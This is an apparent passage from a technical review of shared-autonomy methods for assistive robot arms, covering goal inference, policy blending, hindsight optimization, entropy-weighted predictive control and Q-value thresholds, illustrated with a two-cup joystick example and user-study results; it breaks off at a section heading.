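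p(ξ | g) = Π p(u_t | x_t, g)

They also calculate those probabilities as if the robot were going to do nothing.

A weaker form of the error can remain, because the robot's motion affects the states x_t. Under their cost function, leaving the stick at rest while the gripper is far from every object has the same cost for all goals, so the robot's beliefs don't change. Leaving it at rest while the gripper is close to the red cup has a lower cost if red is the goal, so the belief in red rises. That is sensible if the user brought the gripper there. If the robot brought it there and the user is slow to react, the robot is again learning from its own motion, although a push away from the cup will now have its full effect on the belief.

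### Goals that change and cues that combine

The update so far assumes that the user has one goal from start to finish. After five pushes to the left, the log-odds of red stand at 10, and a user who changes their mind has to push right six times before the robot favours the blue cup. Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, add a small chance, Δ, that the user has switched since the last time step:

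b_t(g) ∝ Π P(cue | g) · Σ P(g | g′)·b_{t−1}(g′)

The sum on the right moves some of the old belief in each goal to the others, and the product then applies the new evidence. Jain and Argall set Δ to 0.1, so with two cups the belief in red can never exceed 0.9 before the next input arrives. Five pushes to the left now take it to 0.98, one push to the right brings it down to 0.51, and a second takes it to 0.12. The drawback is that the belief never reaches 1, even when the user's inputs are consistent.

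The product can include several cues. One version of the program, RBII-1, uses only the distance from the gripper to each object. RBII-2 also uses the direction of the user's input, which it compares with the command a simple controller would give for each goal to produce a score. Jain and Argall chose β for this score by searching for the value that best predicted users' goals in a pilot experiment. Their value, 0.045, depends on the scale of the score, so it can't be compared with the β of 1 in the example.

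Multiplying the cues assumes that they are independent once the goal is known. Distance and direction are not quite independent, since a user who keeps pushing left also ends up nearer the red cup, so the program counts some evidence twice. During assistance, using distance also brings back the self-confirming loop, because the robot moves the gripper towards the goal it favours, which shortens the distance and raises the belief in that goal. The switching probability limits this effect but does not remove its cause.

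Jain and Argall tested the inference on 12 able-bodied novices with a three-axis joystick and a six-jointed Kinova arm. First, the participants watched the arm replay 30 motions that an expert had recorded, and named the object they thought it was heading for. They were right more often than wrong but were unsure much of the time. RBII-2 identified the goal correctly for more of the time than they did.

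The participants then drove the arm themselves through three fetching tasks and one pouring and placing task. In some trials they changed goal midway and pressed a button to mark the change. Four programs tried to infer the goal: the two versions of RBII, one based on which object was nearest, and one based on the path from the starting point. The nearest-object program was correct significantly less of the time than the others (p < .001), because it usually identified the right object only at the end.

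The path-based program tended to recognise the goal earliest, but when the user switched goals it was often confidently wrong. Log-loss penalises confident errors heavily. It is the average negative log of the probability the program gave to the true goal, so a probability of 0.88 scores 0.13 and one of 0.12 scores 2.1. On trials with a change of goal, RBII-2 had a significantly lower log-loss than the path-based program (p < .01), though the two did not differ significantly in how much of the time they were correct. These trials were all unassisted, so the path-based program did not face the feedback problem, which would probably have widened the gap.

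People finished faster and changed modes less often with assistance than without it (p < .001 for both versions). RBII-2 was also faster than RBII-1 (p < .05). Everyone did the unassisted trials first, then RBII-1 and then RBII-2, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### Fitting the model to one person

A single β doesn't fit all users well, because an input that is a clear signal from one person may be close to noise from another. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) compared 8 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people. Measures of how they used the controls, how the robot moved and how hard the task felt differed between the groups and between control interfaces.

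Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, therefore fits β to each user. The person first drives the arm through a training task in which the program knows the true goals. The program then finds the β that gives the lowest log-loss on those recordings and uses it from then on. This takes only a few minutes of driving and doesn't require a diagnosis or description of the person's impairment.

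Twenty-four people without motor impairments took part, along with six prospective users of such arms: four with spinal cord injuries, one with muscular dystrophy and one with cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a three-axis joystick. The other half used a sip-and-puff device, which the user operates by breathing in and out through a tube. It gives only one axis of control, so the arm needs six modes instead of three. Jain reports that a participant's own β predicted their goals better than the values fitted to other people. Six prospective users, split between two devices, are too few to show how large the benefit is for any one condition or interface.

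Using a single β for each person also has limits, because it describes only random errors, with small mistakes more likely than large ones and no preferred direction. If a user's hand always drifts to the right, the error is consistent, and lowering β only makes the robot give less weight to every input, including the good ones. To correct for the drift, the robot would need a model of it.

### Judging a demonstration by what the user could have done

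The noisily rational model compares what the user did with the alternatives the user could have chosen. The designer has to list those alternatives, and *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) shows that the wrong list can reverse the conclusion. In its example, a user wants to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright, but the joystick is so difficult to use that even the user's best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee. The robot has to infer whether the user tilted the cup on purpose.

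They call the set of motions a person is able to produce the choice set, Ξ. The probability of a demonstration then depends on the reward r and on the set:

P(ξ | r, Ξ) = exp(β·r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β·r(ξ′)), summed over the motions ξ′ in Ξ

Suppose the robot considers two rewards. One equals the share of coffee left in the cup, and the other equals the share spilled. With β at 5 and an even prior, a single demonstration that spills 75% gives these results:

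| What the robot assumes the user could have shown | Belief that the user wants the cup upright |
|---|---|
| Spilling 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 0.08 |
| Spilling 75 or 100% (the truth) | 0.78 |
| Spilling 75% only | 0.50 |

In the top row, the robot overestimates what the user can do. It assumes that someone who wanted the cup upright would have picked one of the better motions, so it wrongly concludes that the user wants to spill. In the middle row, the same demonstration is the better of the two available motions, so the robot correctly infers that the user wants the cup upright. In the bottom row, the demonstration is the only motion available, so the robot learns nothing from it.

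Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, with a perfectly rational user, a robot that overestimates the user's choice set becomes certain of the wrong reward in the worst case, while one that underestimates it keeps its original belief. They conclude that robots should err towards underestimating. Real users are not perfectly rational, so the proof applies less directly to them, but the table shows the same pattern with a noisy user.

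The robot can't find the true choice set by waiting for the user to reveal it, because people trying to teach a task avoid showing bad versions of it. With a β of 5 and only two kinds of motion, tilting the cup or turning it upside down, the chance that the user turns it upside down even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

Instead, Jonnavittula and Losey have the software make alternatives from the demonstrations themselves. It bends the path slightly, as a stray push might, and also looks for two similar paths, one that needs fewer inputs and one in which the inputs change less from moment to moment. Anyone who managed the original motion should be able to make these too. If the easier versions spill more coffee, the user was putting in effort to spill less, and the robot can infer that the aim was to keep the cup upright. If the easier versions keep the cup level, the user probably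 tilted it on purpose, as they would to pour.

Ten students tested the method by using a two-axis joystick to control a seven-jointed robot arm. The researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate properly. In one, participants had to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle but could not turn the gripper to get round it. In another, they had to stack a marker while the software added random motion. In the third, moving the coffee cup across the table also tilted the cup. After three to five demonstrations per task, the method estimated the true reward weights more accurately than a standard method, which assumed people could demonstrate any motion and so learned to copy the flawed ones. It also did better than a version that used only the slightly bent paths.

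The students were able-bodied, and all had the same artificial limits. A real impairment may vary from day to day, and the method has settings that may need adjusting for each environment. The basic point still applies to single inputs. A user whose joystick is in wrist mode cannot move the gripper left, so the robot should not treat the lack of a push to the left as evidence that the user doesn't want the red cup.

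### Learning from a push on the arm

Some users can reach the arm and push it. Most robots treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, for instance, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues argue in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* that people push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push contains information about the reward. Their robot learns from the push during the task and replans the rest of its motion accordingly.

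The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ, minus a penalty for the person's effort. In principle, the robot could apply the noisily rational model directly and ask how good each push was for every possible θ. That would mean solving a new planning problem for each θ, which is too slow. Bajcsy and colleagues convert the push into a whole path instead. If ξ_R is the path the robot had planned and U_H is the push, the path the person seems to want is:

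ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

The matrix A⁻¹ spreads a push at one moment smoothly over the path, and μ sets the size of the bend. The robot assumes that the person is more likely to want a path with a high reward and less likely to ask for one far from the present plan:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Φ is the list of feature totals along a path. To normalise this probability, Bajcsy and colleagues approximate it around the robot's planned path, which leaves only the difference between the two paths' rewards. They then assume that the true weights are probably close to the initial guess, with α controlling how far they may stray. The most probable weights follow from setting a derivative to zero, and the result is a one-line update:

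θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Each weight changes in proportion to how much the push changed its feature. The rule has the same form as the one for learning weights from demonstrations, except that it uses the feature values of the robot's current plan instead of the values predicted by the model.

Suppose the arm is carrying the red cup past the jug and the user pushes it away from the jug. The features are clearance from the jug and height above the table, and α is 0.5. If the push raises the path's total clearance from 4.0 to 4.6, the weight on clearance rises by 0.3, say from 0.2 to 0.5. The robot plans again with the new weight and stays further from the jug after the user lets go. If nobody pushes, the path does not change and neither do the weights, so this robot's own movement does not reinforce its guess about what the user wants.

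The method is fast because it keeps only its best estimate of θ and discards the rest of the belief. Unlike in the two-cup example, the robot can't represent uncertainty between two explanations of a push, and it has no measure of confidence for deciding when to be careful.

Ten people with technical backgrounds tried the method on a seven-jointed JACO arm. They had to make the arm keep a cup upright, carry the cup closer to the table or keep it away from a laptop. Compared with impedance control, learning significantly reduced the force people used, the time they spent pushing and the robot's error on the task (p < .0001 for each). On seven-point scales, the average score for how well the robot understood what they wanted rose from 1.7 to 5.1, and for collaboration from 1.8 to 4.8.

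Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable than the one using impedance control, with average scores of 4.7 and 4.9 respectively. One said that pushing the learning robot hard enough sometimes seemed to make it "fall into another mode". The impedance-controlled robot springs back when pushed, which is tiring for the person but easy to predict.

The tasks made learning fairly easy. The researchers chose the correct behaviour and showed it to participants in advance, and the robot considered only two features in each task, its speed and the one that needed correcting. Real pushes change several features at once. In the jug example, the same push might also lift the gripper a little, raising the total height from 3.0 to 3.2. The rule would then raise the weight on height by 0.1, and the robot would start carrying cups higher, although the user never asked for that.

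Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. To prevent it, they update only the weight of the feature that best matches the correction, which here is clearance. A user who wants to change two features must then push twice. In simulation, they found a negligible difference between the fast online method and a much slower offline calculation that solved the full problem. They also point out that learning weights has an advantage over storing the corrected path, because a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will do the same at a second.

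The update needs only the direction and size of U_H. A joystick could supply both for users who cannot push the arm, but Bajcsy and colleagues tested the update with people who could push it. A joystick correction would also depend on the active control mode, so a user in the wrong mode could teach the robot a preference by mistake.

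## Helping before the goal is certain

After one push to the left, the robot's estimated probability that the user wants the red cup rose from 0.50 to 0.88. There is still about a one-in-eight chance that the user wants the blue cup, and the robot has to act before it can find out. It can commit to the more likely cup and adjust how strongly it helps, or it can look for a motion that works reasonably well for both.

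### Blending towards the likeliest goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, set out the approach of committing to one goal, which they call policy blending. The robot predicts the most likely goal, works out the command a_R that would take the arm there, and mixes it with the user's input u in the same kind of weighted sum that SARI uses:

a = (1 − α)·u + α·a_R

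The robot's confidence in its prediction determines the assistance level, α. One measure of confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the most and least likely goals, which for the two cups is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. If the robot sets α to this value, the user supplies 24% of the command. Suppose the user pushes left at 10 cm per second, while the robot's command for the red cup is 6 cm per second left and 8 forward. The arm then moves left at about 7 cm per second and forward at about 6.

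Many older methods fit the same formula. A potential field blends the user's command with a push away from obstacles, at a constant α. A virtual fixture blends the command with its projection onto a path. In a takeover, α jumps from 0 to 1.

The measure of confidence determines when help begins. In their experiments, Dragan and Srinivasa based it on the distance d to the predicted object, with a cutoff D:

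c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

With a cutoff of 20 cm, confidence is 0.5 when the gripper is 10 cm from the cup and zero at 30 cm, however clearly the user has been steering towards it.

Dragan and Srinivasa also tested how strongly α should respond to confidence. Their timid rule increases assistance as confidence rises but levels off before the robot has full control. Their aggressive rule gives the robot full control soon after confidence passes a threshold. Eight students moved their own arms in front of a camera, and a robot arm copied the movements to grasp one of two objects. The target object was either easy or hard to reach. In half the trials, the researchers told the robot which object was the target. In the other half, the robot wrongly assumed the target was the nearer object until the student had steered closer to the correct one.

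Trials took about 28 seconds on average. Those with a wrong prediction took 30.1 seconds longer than those with a right one, and the aggressive rule took 19.4 seconds longer than the timid one. But on hard tasks with a right prediction, the aggressive rule was faster for every student. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive rule would be more efficient overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases. A belief of 0.88 would just meet that standard if the robot's probabilities are accurate. The 16% is a rough guide at best because it comes from eight students using one interface.

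The students mostly preferred whichever rule was faster (r = 0.66). But opinions were split on easy tasks where the robot predicted the goal correctly. Some students preferred the timid rule because they felt more in control, while others followed the aggressive robot's motion without realising that it had taken over. Students also steered less precisely when the help was aggressive, which made their goals harder to predict. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the particular user.

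### How an average can hit the jug

Blending can fail even when the robot knows the goal. Suppose the user is holding the red cup and wants to put it down behind the jug. The user steers round the left side of the jug, and the robot's planner has chosen the right. Either route would work. If each command moves the gripper one unit sideways for every unit forward, the blended sideways motion, counting right as positive, is:

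α·(+1) + (1 − α)·(−1) = 2α − 1

At an assistance level of 0.5, the sideways motion is zero and the gripper goes straight into the jug. If the gripper needs to move at least 0.4 units sideways per unit forward to get past, every assistance level between 0.3 and 0.7 causes a collision. At 0.76, the arm clears the jug on the right, against the user's wishes. An assistance level that starts low and rises gradually with confidence has to pass through the range that causes collisions.

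Javdani and colleagues, who credit the point to a 2015 paper by Trautman, explain that blending combines two independent decisions without evaluating the action the robot will execute. A harmful blended command will therefore go through unless a safety filter catches it afterwards. More certainty about the goal would not help, because the user and the robot have chosen different routes to the same goal.

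Dragan and Srinivasa prove a guarantee about blending that covers getting stuck but does not rule out moving into the jug. The arm stops when the two commands cancel, which happens if the robot's command is −k times the user's and the assistance level is 1/(k + 1). With k at 1, for example, the robot's command is equal and opposite to the user's, and each has half the control. The arm is trapped only if the commands cancel for every input the user could give, or if the robot has full control and commands no motion. Otherwise, the user can always find an input that gets the arm moving again.

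### Minimising the expected cost over all goals

Javdani and colleagues let the robot help without first choosing a goal. They treat the user's goal as a hidden part of the state, which makes the robot's task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where the robot chooses actions using a belief about what it can't observe. The robot can observe the arm and the objects, so it is uncertain only about the goal.

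An exact solution would give the action with the lowest expected total cost for every possible belief. It would take account of what the robot might learn later, since a move that costs a little now could lead to a clearer signal from the user. If π is a policy for the robot and V_g^π(x) is its expected cost when the goal is g, the lowest expected cost is:

V*(b) = min over π of Σ b(g)·V_g^π(x)

A single policy has to cope with every goal here, using only the inputs it sees. Computing the best one is generally intractable when the arm moves continuously. Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimization, which swaps the minimum and the sum:

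V_HS(b) = Σ b(g)·min over π of V_g^π(x) = Σ b(g)·V_g(x)

The robot can now use the best policy for each goal separately, as if someone were going to reveal the goal at the next time step. This makes the estimated cost optimistic, so it can never be higher than the true one. It also makes the calculation easy. For each possible action, the robot takes the cost under each goal, weights it by the belief and adds up the results:

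choose the a that minimises Σ b(g)·Q_g(x, u, a)

The table applies this to the joystick example, where pushing forward has a cost 0.5 higher than the best input and pushing toward the wrong side has a cost 2 higher. The last column shows the assistance level under blending, using the gap between the probabilities as the measure of confidence.

| Belief in red | Expected extra cost of left | Of forward | Of right | Best action on average | Assistance level under blending |
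|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Forward | 0 |
| 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1.46 | Forward | 0.46 |
| 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.76 | Left | 0.76 |
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 1.96 | Left | 0.96 |

When the robot believes either cup is equally likely to be the goal, blending gives no help, while hindsight optimization moves the gripper forward because that is useful for both cups. It moves the gripper left instead once the belief in red passes 0.75. If the belief is still even when the gripper is level with the cups, no motion helps with both. Moving left or right then has the same expected cost as holding still, so neither is a better choice until the user gives another input.

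In the version people tested, the arm adds the robot's velocity to the user's. The software calculates Q_g as if the user will let go of the joystick and the robot will finish the task. This is unrealistic, but it means that errors in predicting the user's future inputs can't affect the result. When the gripper gets close to a probable target, the help fades so that the user can adjust the final position.

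Scoring the combined action avoids the averaging failure only if the score includes the obstacle. If hitting the jug adds a 100-point penalty whichever cup the user wants, moving forward has a very high expected cost when the gripper is one step away, and the robot won't do it. But Javdani and colleagues' cost function leaves out obstacles, so if the cups stood further back than the jug, their robot would score moving forward as helpful for both cups and drive into the jug.

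#### What the approximation gives up

Hindsight optimization assumes that the robot is about to learn the goal anyway, so it gives no value to actions that would reveal the goal. Suppose the red and blue cups stand one behind the other, so that the user pushes forward for either. If the robot first moved sideways, which takes one extra step, the user's next push would be different for each cup. Without the side step, the robot picks the wrong cup half the time and then needs four steps to recover. The side step would save one step on average, but the robot never takes it because hindsight optimization counts only the extra step.

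Javdani and colleagues consider this an acceptable loss in shared control, because a user who steers all the time provides information anyway. They also cite earlier evidence that people get frustrated when a system treats them as an oracle to consult. A robot that moved the gripper just to test its user's reactions would probably frustrate them too. The argument is weaker for users who find each input tiring and would rather give one deliberate answer than steer continuously.

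### The grasping and feeding studies

Javdani and colleagues first compared hindsight optimization with blending on a simple task. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. They were faster with hindsight optimization (p = .006) and used the joysticks less (p = .021).

Participants leaned towards blending, averaging 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), though with ten people the difference from neutral was not significant. They felt significantly more in control with blending (p = .007). One participant recognised that hindsight optimization was a little faster but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own."

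The recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some people who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work and gave only enough input to steer it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. In the trial that Javdani and colleagues plot for one of them, the user opposed both the help the robot gave and the help it would have given had it known the goal. That user therefore objected to how the robot moved, which a more accurate belief about the goal would not have fixed.

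Letting the robot do the work also breaks the model's assumption that users ignore the help. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) instead models how the user adapts. Its robot tries to guide the user towards an effective strategy, sometimes against the user's own preference, while keeping the user's trust. Javdani and colleagues call this approach more general but computationally intractable for continuous motion.

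The feeding study was closer to real use. Participants used a two-axis joystick with three modes and a Kinova Mico, a robot arm of the type mounted on wheelchairs, with a fork in its gripper. They had to line up the fork above one of three bites of food, and the robot then speared the bite and served it. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed the results of 22. Each person was meant to do five trials each with direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself.

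| Compared with | Success rate | Time | Mode switches | Joystick input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Higher (p = .021) | Shorter (p < .001) | Fewer (p < .001) | Less (p < .001) |
| Blending | Higher (p = .0498) | Shorter (p < .001) | Fewer (p < .001) | Less (p < .001) |
| Full autonomy | No significant difference | Longer (p = .001) | No significant difference | More (p < .001) |

The table compares hindsight optimization with the other methods. Eight of the 22 participants never changed mode while using hindsight optimization. Blending was not significantly better than direct control on success, time or mode switches.

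Blending did badly because it started helping so late. On average, it took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold and assisted for only 31% of the time. The hardest part of the task was turning the fork to point downwards, which came at the start and was the same for all three bites. One participant said that with blending, "most of the hard work was done by me." Hindsight optimization could help turn the fork before it was clear which bite the user wanted.

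These figures apply to one version of blending, in which confidence depended on the distance to the nearest target, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's study. Help therefore could not begin until the fork was close. A blend based on the robot's belief might have started sooner, though it would still have given no help while the three bites were equally likely. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap such a blend would have closed.

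This time, participants liked hindsight optimization more than blending (p = .012) and ranked it higher (p = .006), even though they again felt less in control with it. On average, they ranked direct control above both blending and full autonomy, though not significantly. Some participants disliked full autonomy because they couldn't choose what to eat. Together, the two studies suggest that people accept a loss of control when the task is hard and the help comes early. But the studies differed in task, interface and participants, so difficulty may not be the only reason.

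With hindsight optimization, when the camera's estimate of a bite's position was slightly off, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting this conflict and reducing the help.

One good argument for committing to a goal is that the robot can then use a slower planner that finds better motions. In another experiment, people tied ribbons round boxes while a separate robot stamped them. They spent less time idle and less time in collision with the robot when it used hindsight optimization, but the results for total time were mixed because a robot committed to one goal could plan better motions. At the table, a robot could plan for both cups at first and switch to a detailed plan once one of them was nearly certain to be the goal.

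### Training the belief and the assistance together

Both methods so far take the belief as given. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (January 2026) describes BRACE, a system that adjusts the belief to make the assistance work better. BRACE starts with a noisily rational user model, which scores each input by how far its direction and size are from the ideal for each goal. The researchers fitted this model to 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known goals. On new recordings, the model identified the goal correctly 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2% after half.

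A neural network then takes in the scene, the user's input and the probabilities of all the goals, and outputs an assistance level. The system uses this level to blend the user's command with that of an "expert" policy trained separately in advance. Reinforcement learning trains the network, and the same reward signal also adjusts the model that estimates the goal probabilities. The researchers had noticed that statistically accurate probabilities could still lead to badly timed assistance, such as the system backing off in a narrow passage.

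Joint training makes the belief harder to interpret, because a value of 0.88 then reflects what worked well for control as well as how often the goal turns out to be the red cup. The reward includes the log probability of the true goal, which should limit how far the belief drifts from that frequency. But anyone using the belief for another purpose, such as deciding when to override the user, would have to check its accuracy again.

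The BRACE paper also gives two mathematical results, one of which is that the best assistance level falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as obstacles become more restrictive. The proof assumes that extra assistance helps more with the true goal than with the average goal. That assumption fails in the feeding study, where early help was the most useful. Turning the fork downwards helped equally with all three bites, so uncertainty about the goal was no reason to reduce assistance.

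The other result is that a system can choose a better assistance level by using its whole belief about the goal instead of only the most likely goal. Suppose the best level is 0.8 for the red cup and 0.2 for the blue one, the belief in red is 0.7, and the loss is the squared distance from the best level. A system that considers only the red cup sets the level to 0.8 and has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.108. The level that minimizes expected loss is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, which has an expected loss of 0.076. The reduction in expected loss would be a quarter as large if the best levels for the two cups were half as far apart, and zero if they were equal. This supports giving the network the full belief, but it does not prove that joint training helps.

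BRACE succeeded in 81.5% of trials with the pretrained belief frozen, and in 94.9% with the longest joint training that started from that belief. This large gap is the evidence for joint training, but another test makes it hard to interpret. Replacing the belief with equal probabilities for all goals reduced success by only 7.4% and gave an average time of 3.96 seconds, compared with 4.13 seconds for the frozen belief. If the two tests used the same setting, an accurate but frozen belief performed worse than equal probabilities. The paper also calls the frozen version its "MAP baseline", a term for using only the most likely goal, so the test may have both removed joint training and reduced the belief to a single goal.

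#### Results with people and in simulation

Twelve people without relevant neurological conditions used a game controller to move a cursor past obstacles to a target. Each did 72 trials with each control method. They used BRACE, unassisted control, and a version in which they set the assistance level themselves. They also used a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to assist without an explicit belief, and IDA, which intervenes only when it rates the expert's action above the user's.

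| Condition | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

The paper's gains in success rate are relative increases. Its "36.3% higher" success rate compared with no assistance is a rise of 26.2 percentage points, and its 6.3% gain over IDA is a rise of 5.8 points. The abstract also gives an 87% improvement in path efficiency over unassisted control, but the average in the results rises from 0.43 to 0.89, which is a 107% improvement.

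The average assistance level rose from 0.28 at the start of a trial to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. The researchers see this as confirming their theory, but their reward subtracts points for assistance far from a target and adds points for it near one, so they had trained the system to behave that way. For a task like feeding, where the early part is hard and the same for every goal, a designer would have to change those terms.

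The other two tests used simulated arms and simulated users. In one, the "user" was the expert policy with 30% random noise added, so mixing in more of the expert was bound to remove noise. In the other, the arm had to put a cube into one of three similar bins. BRACE succeeded in 86% of trials, compared with 74% for DQN and 68% for IDA. It also had the fewest collisions, averaging 0.22, compared with 0.41 and 0.58.

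That is an improvement, but BRACE still hits obstacles. It executes a blend of the user's and the expert's commands, so when they choose opposite sides of the jug, it can avoid the jug only by moving the assistance level out of the dangerous range. It can learn to do this, since it receives the distances to obstacles and loses points for collisions, but nothing forces it to. BRACE also depends on its expert. It coped well with poor experts in tests, succeeding 90.5% of the time with one that managed 63.1% alone, but the paper acknowledges that it can't overcome a fundamentally flawed one.

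### Using entropy to divide control

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use a fixed formula to set the level of assistance. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one goal has all the probability and highest when all goals are equally likely. Dividing by the highest possible value gives a number between 0 and 1:

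Ĥ = −Σ b(g) log b(g) / log n

Here n is the number of goals. The user's command gets a weight of Ĥ and the robot's goals get 1 − Ĥ. For two cups, this is more cautious than using the gap between the probabilities:

| Belief in red | Assistance level from the gap | Robot's weight from entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

The weights go into a model predictive controller, which plans a few steps ahead, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again. Leaving out a term for the gripper's orientation, the controller minimises this cost at each of the next ten steps:

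Ĥ·‖p − p_h‖² + (1 − Ĥ)·Σ b(g)·‖p − g‖²

Here p is the gripper's planned position, p_h is the position the user has commanded and g is the position of a goal. The plan also has to stay within speed limits and keep a minimum distance from obstacles. These constraints apply to the motion the arm will actually make, so if the controller has the jug's position, it can't average two routes into one that hits the jug.

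Like hindsight optimization, this controller considers every goal. Because it squares the distances, the position that minimises the robot's part of the cost is the average of the goals, weighted by the belief. If the cups are 30 cm to either side of the centre and the belief in red is 0.88, the robot pulls towards a point 22.8 cm to the left, about 7 cm short of the red cup. The point moves closer to the cup as the belief grows, but at 0.98 it is still about 1 cm short. The user's input makes up some of the difference.

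The system estimates the user's goal from motion and from the user's gaze, which an eye tracker measures. Gaze can show the goal before the arm has moved far. The paper describes the motion cue inconsistently, as the user's directional input in one place and as the robot's motion in another. If the system uses the robot's motion, it could count its own help as evidence about the user's goal.

Twenty people (average age 22) used a gamepad and a camera view to pick three items from a container in a set order. They did the task with this shared controller and with two others that also plan ahead but base their help on distance. A-MPC accounts for all the objects. B-MPC must be given the goal in advance and leaves the user in control until the gripper is close to it.

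| Controller | Time per item | Path length | Joystick input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based | 4.40 s | 0.47 m | 19.7 |
| B-MPC | 11.22 s | 0.84 m | 49.8 |
| A-MPC | 24.70 s | 2.37 m | 108.1 |

All the differences were significant (p < .001). The entropy-based controller took an average of 2.6 seconds to reach 90% confidence in a target, yet it was more than twice as fast as B-MPC, which was given the target from the start. As in the feeding study, late help hurt performance, even when the robot had the right goal.

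Participants rated their control over the robot at 5.65 out of 7 with the entropy-based controller and 5.80 with B-MPC. The difference was not significant, even though the robot's average share of control was 0.68 with the entropy-based controller and 0.23 with B-MPC. In the feeding study, by contrast, each increase in autonomy reduced the feeling of control. The results may differ because the entropy-based controller usually identified the right item quickly, so participants had little reason to resist it, but the study did not test this.

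The arm only had to move to a position, without turning its gripper. The results don't include collisions, so the obstacle restriction remains unproven with users. Genua and colleagues have not yet tested the controller without gaze, so some of the gain may come from better inference rather than the entropy rule. Neither their user studies nor BRACE's included hindsight optimization, although it could already help at a belief of 0.50, when the entropy rule gives the robot no weight.

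## Correcting inputs that the robot scores as poor

Blending and hindsight optimization alter almost every command the user gives, including the good ones. A robot can instead score each input first and execute it unchanged if its action value is close to the best available. Otherwise, the robot executes a better action, preferably one close to what the user asked for.

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this without a list of goals or a model of the user. Its reward has the known and user-supplied parts described earlier, and the software learns the action values by trial and error.

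### Learning values with the user's input as an observation

A neural network takes in the state x and the user's current input u, which it treats as one more sensor reading, and outputs a value Q(x, u, a) for every possible action. If attempts in which the user pushed left have mostly ended well when the arm went to the red cup, the network will give leftward motion a higher value when the user pushes left than when the user pushes right, even though nobody has specified that there are two cups.

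The training method is Q-learning. When action a earns reward r and leads to state x′, where the user gives input u′, the software moves Q(x, u, a) towards:

r + γ · max Q(x′, u′, a′), over the actions a′

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the user reports success at the end of an attempt, the value of the last action rises, and repeated updates pass the increase back to earlier actions.

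Standard deep Q-learning updates the network after every step, which can make the controls lag, so the researchers update it only between attempts. They also train it without a person first, because learning from scratch would take more attempts than a person could reasonably make.

The network receives only the current input, so it can't combine evidence from successive inputs as a Bayesian belief does. The researchers found that it worked better on their tasks than a network with memory, though they expect that inferring intent generally requires memory. In simulation, the assistant did better when it received an inferred goal instead of the raw input. Inferring a goal requires a list of possible goals, so learning from raw inputs makes most sense when the designer can't write one.

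### The threshold rule

An action is acceptable if it satisfies:

Q′(a) ≥ (1 − α)·Q′(a*), where Q′(a) = Q(a) − min Q

Here a* is the best action and min Q is the lowest value of any action in the current state. The symbol α now stands for the tolerance, so a higher α means less help. The robot executes the acceptable action nearest to the user's input.

Subtracting the lowest value keeps the rule usable when values are negative. Without this step, if the best action were worth −5 and the tolerance were 0.2, an action would need a value of at least −4, which no action would reach.

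Suppose the gripper is one step from the jug and the network produces the values below.

| Action | Value | Value minus the lowest | Tolerance 0 (needs 20) | Tolerance 0.2 (needs 16) | Tolerance 1 (needs 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8 | 20 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Slightly left | 7 | 19 | Rejected | Allowed | Allowed |
| Forward, into the jug | −12 | 0 | Rejected | Rejected | Allowed |
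| Slightly right | 5 | 17 | Rejected | Allowed | Allowed |
| Right | 3 | 15 | Rejected | Rejected | Allowed |

If the user pushes forward with the tolerance set to 0, the arm goes left, because the robot always takes the best action. At 0.2, slightly left and slightly right are equally close to the input. The rule doesn't say how to break the tie, but choosing the action with the higher value gives slightly left. At 1, the arm hits the jug.

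With a tolerance of 0.2, the robot also changes a push to the right into a slight push to the right. The original push was harmless but served the presumed goal less well, so the same threshold produces some overrides that depend on what the user wants and others that don't.

#### What the crash penalty does to the scale

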